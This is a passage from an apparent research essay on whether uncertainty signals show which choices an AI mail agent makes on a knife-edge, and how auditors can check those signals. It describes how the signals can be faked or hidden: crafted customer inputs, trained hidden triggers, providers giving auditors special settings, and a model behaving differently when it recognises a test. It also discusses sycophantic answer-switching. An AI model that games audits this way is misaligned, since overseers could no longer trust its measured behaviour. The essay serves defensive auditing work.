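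The same table also shows that sampling disagreement misses many switches. When a hundred samples all give the same answer, the 95% upper limit on the combined probability of all other answers is about 4%, which corresponds to a margin above 3. Yet models abandoned between 10% and 29% of the answers on which every sample had agreed. Guo and colleagues attribute these switches to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with users. If they are right, a user's disagreement is often enough to overcome a wide margin.

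The forecast also worked far better for some models than for others. In economics, Llama 3.3 (70B) switched its answer on 7% of the questions with unanimous samples and 77% of those with divided samples. In business, Olmo 3.1 (32B) switched its answer on about 5% of the questions in each group. An observer would need to check the forecast on the mail agent's own model before relying on it.

Other work confirms that a choice made with a high initial probability can still change. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *JevOut* that added context could redirect between 45.5% and 67.3% of correct choices that four systems had first made with a probability of at least 90%. Most of the items were questions with a known answer, and the rest were choices between software tools.

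Measures of internal uncertainty have done little better. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tried to talk models out of their views on 12 health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. They could read token probabilities in two of the models. In Qwen3.5 (9B), the size of the change in view correlated at 0.18 with the gap between stated confidence and internal certainty. In Llama 3.3 (70B), it correlated at 0.19 with the change in entropy during the attempt. Each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how far views changed. The Llama measure can be calculated only after the attempt at persuasion, so it can't be used to forecast the result.

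A test can also make an answer look more stable than it is by showing the model its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, gave them advice from a fictitious second model, and asked again. Gemma 3 (12B) changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. If the mail agent can see that it has already promised the customer a reply about the fault, its next choice may be consistent mainly because of that promise. This is another reason to start every run afresh.

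It is also unclear whether how easily an agent is persuaded in conversation predicts what it later does. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found no reliable link between how often agents changed a stated opinion and how much persuasion altered their behaviour in later coding and web-research tasks. A mail agent that readily changes its opinion about honesty when a customer argues with it may still handle the next fault report as it did before.

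### A forecast that worked on chest X-rays

The strongest positive result for any of these signals comes from medical imaging. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked a fine-tuned MedGemma 4B model 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an image shows fluid around the lungs. They calculated the entropy of each answer from a single pass through the network. They then reworded each question about five times and recorded whether any rewording changed the answer.

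Entropy predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.821 on a second set of X-rays and 0.83 for a different model. Excluding rewordings that altered the type of question or added a negation barely changed the result.

Entropy should forecast which answers will flip when a question is reworded. With only two possible answers, entropy falls as the difference between their logits grows in either direction, so ranking questions by entropy is the same as ranking them by margin. A rewording moves the difference a little, and the answer flips if the difference changes sign. Only experiments can show how far rewordings move it, so the researchers had to measure how well the forecast worked.

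This test also took the answer from the logits without a random draw, so a change of answer almost certainly came from the new wording. The comparison of entropy and flips in everyday dilemmas is weaker on this point, because many of its flips would have occurred even if the same request had been repeated unchanged.

An AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many errors. When Sadanandan and Behzadan set aside the fifth of questions with the highest entropy, the flip rate fell from 12.1% for all questions to 5.7% for the rest. This implies that about 38% of the questions they set aside flipped, and that the screen missed about 38% of all flips. A firm could accept that when deciding which messages a manager should read first, but not as proof that the remaining messages were safe.

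Several things may prevent the result from carrying over to conflicts between values:

- The X-ray questions have right answers. High entropy there may reflect an unclear image, whereas the mail agent may see the facts clearly and still weigh honesty and deference almost equally.
- The method reads the logits of a one-word answer. An outsider often can't get them, and an agent that reasons first may have settled the matter before it writes the final word.
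- The researchers had trained the model to answer consistently when a question is reworded. This cut its flip rate from 74% to 13%, so the test mostly had to pick out a few unstable answers among many stable ones.
- A rewording of an X-ray question has no preferred answer. A customer's plea does, and it may push some choices much harder than others.

The last difference matters most for an attacker's cue. If rewordings shift the agent's preferences slightly and in random directions, a narrow margin is almost enough to predict that a choice will change. But the effect of a cue that appeals to one of the agent's values also depends on how strongly the agent responds to that value.

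### A test for the mail agent

A direct test would start with perhaps a hundred emails that set honesty against deference, some close and some lopsided. For each email, the observer would calculate the signals from one batch of runs and measure the share before any cue from a separate batch, so that one chance result can't distort both. The observer would then add a cue for telling the customer in some runs and a matched cue for asking the manager in others.

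The results should include the shift in both percentage points and log-odds. If signals of closeness predict only the percentage-point shift, near-ties change more only because the same log-odds shift moves a share further when it is near 50%. The signals would still help a firm decide which messages to check. If they also predict the log-odds shift, cues have a stronger effect on close choices. The signals should also predict changes better than a simple forecast that applies the same log-odds shift to every email's measured share, since otherwise they add no information beyond that share.

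No published experiment on value conflicts has all these parts. Until one does, an observer has to interpret the signals together, and some combinations are ambiguous. Suppose the mail agent tells the customer in every run of the original email but asks the manager on half of the rewordings. The choice may be settled under each wording but depend strongly on the wording. Or the two options may be nearly tied, with a low temperature making the answers look consistent, in which case a slight effect from rewording can reverse every answer. A tendency to pick the first option on a list can make the results even harder to interpret, because it matters most near a tie.

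Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples helps to predict correct answers, but in a value conflict the two may measure different things. In the table, "many flips" means more than the retest baseline, and "few flips" means about as many as the baseline.

| What the observer finds | Simplest reading | Rival explanations | A useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples split, many flips | A near-tie that wording can tip | The agent is unsure of the facts, or the rewordings changed them | State the disputed facts in every version |
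| Samples split, few flips | A near-tie that these rewordings don't affect | The agent read different documents in different runs, or picks between two firm rules at random | Restart from the decision point and vary the customer's wait |
| Samples agree, many flips | A settled choice for each wording, with a strong effect of wording | A low temperature or cached answers hide a near-tie, or the agent favours a position on the list | Check the settings and swap the order of the options |
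| Samples agree, few flips | A settled choice | The rewordings are too alike, or the agent can see its earlier answer | Start afresh and try matched cues for both options |
| Samples split, high stated confidence | A near-tie between two options the agent finds acceptable | The agent is defending the action it has just taken, or gives a high number for everything | Ask for the expected share in a new session |
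| Samples agree, low stated confidence | A firm choice, with doubt about whether it is right | The agent sounds unsure about all moral questions, or a low temperature hides a near-tie | Ask the same about an obviously lopsided case |
| Opposite cues move the choice the same way | The agent resists one of the cues | Both cues draw attention to the same fact, or any added sentence has this effect | Add an irrelevant sentence of the same form |

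## How the signals can be faked or hidden

When a firm refers its agent's close choices to a manager, someone may gain by changing which choices look close. Suppose the firm uses the three-run rule, which refers a choice unless three simulated runs all agree. A customer might use spoofing, which makes a settled choice look close, by adding a line that splits the runs on a routine request. The request would then go to the manager. Another customer might use suppression, which makes a close choice look settled, by adding a line that makes all three runs favour admitting fault. The agent would then send the admission without the manager reading it.

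"Faked" and "hidden" both need a baseline. If a customer adds a line to an email and three runs then agree, the runs correctly show what the agent does with that email, but they mislead the firm because the same facts without the line would have split them. A reading can also be wrong about the agent itself, for instance if a provider gives an auditor different settings from those its customers get. The auditor has to run the email without the added line to detect the first problem, and use the agent as an ordinary customer would to detect the second.

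### What the firm loses

Spoofing some choices can also hide others, because it uses up reviewers' time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that human review capacity is limited, so the downside of one more referral depends on how many are already waiting. Suppose 50 of the mail agent's choices each day are near-ties, and the manager can read 100 choices a day. If someone adds 400 spoofed cases that the manager can't tell from real ones, the manager will read only about 11 of the 50 near-ties. The rest will have to wait or go out unread.

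Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, demonstrated an early version of this attack. They attacked systems that decline to answer when they can't guarantee that a prediction is robust. By tampering with the training, they made these systems decline far more often, which shifts the work to a fallback that may be a human operator. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), which tested image classifiers, describes itself as the first study of attacks on systems that learn when to consult an expert.

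The owner of a model may also want a settled choice to look like a close call. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain", which sends them into a slow, demanding review that many will abandon. A kettle maker could similarly delay fault notices by making each one look like a close call that has to wait for the manager.

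Hiding a contested choice usually takes a smaller push than making a settled one look contested. A choice with a 55% share has a margin of only 0.2, so a cue that pushes it 2.7 units towards telling raises the share to 95%. The chance that the three-run rule refers the choice then falls from 74% to 15%. An equal push towards asking would lower that chance nearly as much. For a choice with a 99% share, a 2.7-unit push the other way lowers the share to 87% and raises the chance of a referral from 3% to only 34%. Single sentences have shifted some models' average choices by more than 2.7 units.

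### Attacks through the input

The customer who writes to the mail agent controls only part of its input. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far such a person could lower a model's stated confidence. They searched for small edits to questions with known answers, mainly on Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-3.5. One attack affected 29% of questions and lowered stated confidence by an average of 5.8 points across all questions. Another affected 43% and lowered it by an average of 7.6 points. On the affected questions, the average drop was about 18 points. The largest average reduction they report is 30%.

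The edits often changed the answer too. The stronger of these two attacks changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. So an attacker who wants the mail agent to tell the customer but seem unsure would often get a different action instead.

How much the stated confidence fell also depended on how the researchers asked for it. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 gave an average confidence of 94.7 when it added a single number to its answer, and the weaker attack lowered this only to 94.4. When it rated each step of its reasoning first, its overall confidence fell from 69.5 to 62.4. Confidence may have held steady in the simpler format only because the numbers were stuck near the top of the scale.

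Input attacks can also affect sampling disagreement, and the evidence for this covers newer models. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in three unusual ways and drew ten answers to each from four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The three kinds of rewriting raised the entropy of the answers by 12%, 48% and 65% on average, while average accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its level on the original questions. In a choice between two options, a 65% rise in entropy is equivalent to the more common answer's share falling from 90% to 77%.

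Biéchy and colleagues wanted to measure uncertainty better, but a customer who controls the wording of an email might fake uncertainty by producing the same effect. *Chatter Attack* (2026) found that an attack meant to make models waste computation also raised token-level uncertainty in a small reasoning model.

The evidence that inputs can suppress these signals is less direct. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o mini, using trivia and mathematics questions. Typos and earlier chat history did little harm to most methods. Text designed to make the models overconfident did much more harm, making most methods worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods based on agreement between samples were less affected than the others, while those based on token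 probabilities were affected most in GPT-4o mini. However, these scores measure how well each method ranks answers, and a ranking can get worse without making close choices look settled.

None of these studies measured flip rates across an auditor's own rewordings. The results are hard to predict because a rewording may remove the exact words an attack depends on but keep an argument that sways the agent.

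### Attacks through training

Someone who can retrain a model has far more control over how uncertain it looks. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four open models to respond to a hidden trigger in a multiple-choice question. When the trigger was present, the model spread its probability more evenly over the options, but the most probable option stayed the same. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on every test question in three models and on 97.2% in the fourth.

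Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, however small, so their success rates show that uncertainty reliably rose, but not by how much. The attack also carried over less well to new settings in one of the models, Mistral 7B, where the success rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on medical questions.

The answer stays the same in such an attack only if the software always picks the most probable option. The mail agent samples its words, so a trigger that lowered its probability of telling from 99% to 55% would make it ask the manager in about 45 of 100 runs. Repeated sampling would correctly show a near-tie for that email, but an auditor could wrongly conclude that honesty and deference were closely balanced when a trigger had produced the split.

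Rabanser and colleagues showed that an owner can choose which cases look uncertain. They proved that an owner can always build a network that adds fixed amounts to the logits in a chosen region of inputs and behaves exactly like the original everywhere else. In the one-word version of the mail case, adding 4.4 to the logit for ASK would cut TELL's margin over ASK from 4.6 to 0.2.

They then trained small classifiers of images and tabular records to produce the effect. One model predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The researchers lowered its confidence only for people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Its accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

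Training can also hide close choices without any attacker. Biéchy and colleagues start from a standard formula for the model that reinforcement learning ideally produces. If the reward depends only on the final answer $y$ to a request $x$, the formula becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. For a choice between A and B, the new margin is the old margin plus

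$$\frac{R_A - R_B}{\beta}$$

Suppose the two options start in a tie and the reward for A is higher by 0.1. The model picks A 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.02$. The margin really has grown, because the choices are less noisy, but the reward still favours A by only 0.1. An auditor who sees 99.3% could easily mistake this slight difference in reward for a strong preference.

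*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examines stated and measured confidence on questions with right answers. It argues that a common form of reinforcement learning pushes models towards overconfidence, even if they start out well calibrated.

### The provider and the model itself

A company that serves a model can change how contested its choices look without retraining it. It can make runs agree more often by lowering the temperature or reusing cached answers, or less often by raising the temperature or sending some requests to a different model. Stated confidence is even easier to change, because the provider's software can edit the text before the customer sees it.

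A provider can distort these signals by accident, as happened with the Gemini endpoint that did not fully apply the requested temperature. A provider that wanted to mislead auditors could use special settings only for accounts that seem to belong to auditors. An account that submits a hundred copies of one email is easy to spot.

The model might behave differently if it can recognise a test. It could make a near-tie look settled by taking the same option, such as asking the manager, whenever an email seems artificial. This would work even when every run starts afresh and the model can't tell that the same email has arrived a hundred times, because it doesn't have to adjust one run to fit the others. A question about its confidence reveals the test, so stated confidence is probably the easiest of the three signals for a model to control.

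The table sorts the cases by who interferes and in which direction. "Plausible" means the effect follows from how the signal works, and "untested" means the studies of input attacks did not measure the effect and the outcome is unclear.

| Who interferes, and in which direction | Sampling disagreement | Flip rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the input, spoofing | Shown on factual questions | Untested | Shown on factual questions |
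| Writer of the input, suppression | Plausible, since a cue can make mixed choices nearly unanimous | Untested | Plausible |
| Trainer, spoofing | Shown for token probabilities, which determine the samples | Plausible | Plausible |
| Trainer, suppression | Shown as a side effect of ordinary training | Shown on chest X-rays, as an intended improvement | Shown as a side effect of training |
| Provider, spoofing | Plausible, through a higher temperature | Plausible, for the same reason | Plausible, by editing the reply |
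| Provider, suppression | Shown by accident, through a temperature that was not applied | Plausible, through special treatment of auditors | Plausible, by editing the reply |
| Model itself, spoofing | Plausible if it recognises the test | Plausible if it recognises the test | Plausible |
| Model itself, suppression | Plausible if it recognises the test | Plausible if it recognises the test | Plausible |

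The demonstrations of deliberate attacks all used tasks with right answers, which made it possible to check that accuracy stayed the same while uncertainty changed. An auditor of the mail agent has no accuracy to check, so tampering could be harder to notice.

### What an auditor can do

The simplest precaution is for auditors to draw the samples themselves. An auditor who relies on a developer's table of choice shares can't tell whether the developer left out some runs or used a different temperature. Sampling from several ordinary accounts over several days avoids this and makes the tests harder to recognise.

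It doesn't protect against a hidden trigger, though. The models that Zeng and colleagues altered behaved normally on questions without the trigger, so an auditor who writes all the test emails would probably never set it off. Rerunning real customers' emails would reproduce the effect but wouldn't show what caused it. Removing the trigger is also difficult. When Zeng and colleagues trained the altered Mistral model further on clean data, the attack still succeeded every time. A filter for suspicious words lowered its success rate only to 98%, and deleting a fifth of the model's parameters lowered it to 76.8%.

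Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the model's owner. In the system that Rabanser and colleagues propose, the owner commits to one model and then proves that the reported confidences came from it. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it doesn't reveal the data behind it. It took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case for a model that guesses people's ages from photographs. Language models are usually much larger, so the method is probably impractical for them for now.

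Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the owner ran the model honestly. A model altered to look uncertain about young borrowers does compute low confidence for them, so it can pass. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compare confidence with accuracy on reference cases, and look for groups where the model is right much more often than its confidence implies.

#### Private rewordings

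A developer who knows which rewordings an auditor will use can train the agent to answer all of them alike. Keeping the rewordings private prevents this only for a while, because the provider sees every reworded email that passes through its service, so the auditor needs a steady supply of new ones. Even new rewordings will fail to expose an agent whose training has made it consistent across wordings in general.

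Ordinary rewordings may reveal little about current models. Biéchy and colleagues compared rephrased questions with plain repetition on four models and three question sets, using three measures of calibration. Rephrasing was significantly better in 3 of the 36 comparisons and significantly worse in 3. The more unusual rewrites that had raised entropy did better, and the best kind reduced calibration error by 15.8% on average.

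Biéchy and colleagues think these rewrites recover uncertainty that training had hidden. If they are right, an auditor could use the rewrites to undo suppression. To test whether the strange text simply confused the models, they used school mathematics problems, which the models answered correctly about 95% of the time. The rewrites did not significantly harm accuracy or calibration on these problems, but random noise did.

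That check also depends on having cases with known right answers. If the mail agent's runs disagree after an unusual rewrite, the auditor can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the rewrite exposed a near-tie or created one. The auditor can test this by applying the same rewrite to an email that one of the firm's written rules clearly settles. If the runs disagree there too, the rewrite is adding noise.

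#### Signals that fail in different ways

An attack on one signal may leave another unchanged. If a customer's wording lowers the mail agent's stated confidence from 90 to 60 but the agent still tells the customer in all twenty runs, the auditor has a reason to look at the wording. Averaging the two signals would hide this discrepancy, but Bakman and colleagues found that simple averages of several uncertainty scores improved the detection of wrong answers, so it is better to keep both the average and the separate readings.

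A discrepancy is only weak evidence of tampering, because stated confidence and sampling often disagree when nobody has interfered. An attack on the model's weights can also change several signals together. If training makes the agent tell the customer in every run, on every rewording and with high stated confidence, there is no discrepancy to find. For factual errors, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) similarly finds that measures based on meaning and measures based on token probabilities miss different errors, but that errors a model makes confidently every time remain hard to detect.

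#### Choices of known closeness

An auditor can also mix in test emails for which they already know how close the agent's choice is. Some should be clearly settled, for instance by a written rule. Others should be near-ties, which the auditor can find by varying the customer's wait until the agent tells half the time. If the signals no longer separate the two groups, something has interfered with the agent or the measurement.

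Like the reference set that Rabanser and colleagues use, this can only reveal tampering in the kinds of cases it includes. An auditor who picked 100 loan applications at random would get about two from the group for which the researchers had lowered the model's confidence, and would have an 11% chance of getting none. Tampering became harder to detect as the researchers removed more of these cases from the reference set.

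The test emails must also resemble the real ones. Bakman and colleagues set cut-offs to catch a chosen fraction of wrong answers, then measured the fraction caught on new questions. For stated confidence in Llama 3 (8B), the result missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points when both sets of questions were trivia, and by 28 when the cut-off came from mathematics questions and the new questions were trivia. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between samples, missed by about 4 and 7 points respectively. A cut-off that works on emails about kettles may therefore fail on emails about refunds, even without tampering.

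When a test email poses a value conflict, the auditor knows how closely balanced the agent's choice is only from earlier measurements. If someone altered the agent before those measurements, the auditor's baseline is wrong. An innocent update can also change how often the agent picks each option, so a shift on the test emails is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

### Fixed answers and the auditor

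Attackers can also use accurate information about how close an agent's choices are. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* notes that well-calibrated confidence scores can strengthen safety mechanisms, but exposing them may reveal patterns that help someone plan an attack. A firm might respond by hiding the variation in the agent's answers. It could store the agent's first answer to each email and return it whenever the same email arrives, or run the agent at a temperature close to zero.

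Storing the agent's first answer and reusing it does stop the simplest attack, which is to resend the same email until the agent admits fault. If the agent admits fault in 45% of runs, a customer who sends the email three times has an 83% chance of getting at least one admission. With a stored answer, the second and third emails get the same reply as the first.

But an outside auditor who sends the email a hundred times now gets a hundred identical replies, though the choice is still as fragile as before. Storing an answer doesn't change the agent's margin, and lowering the temperature raises it only by removing noise. In the one-word version of the mail case, the logits are still 2.2 for TELL and 2.0 for ASK.

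A low temperature can make a cue more dependable. Suppose a closing line adds 0.3 to the logit for ASK. At a temperature of 1, the agent's share of telling falls from 55% to 48%, so anyone using the line still can't count on the agent to ask. Near zero, the line switches the answer from telling to asking on practically every run. An attacker can find such a line by trying different wordings, even if the agent never gives two different replies to the same email. An auditor can do the same, but has to repeat the search for every email of interest, while the attacker needs only one that works.

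A better compromise is to give the two groups different access. Customers would get one reply, while an approved auditor could draw repeated samples at the settings customers get and read the token probabilities. The auditor could then publish how many near-ties there were and which values they involved, but keep the emails private. But researchers without approval would see less than they do now, readers would have to trust the auditor's count, and the auditor would need assurance that customers were using the same model. A leaked list of near-ties would be very useful to an attacker.

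For the most important choices, the firm can try to remove the near-tie rather than hide it, for instance by writing a rule on fault notices. To check whether the rule has widened the margin, the auditor can then add the closing lines that used to change the agent's choice and count how often they still do.
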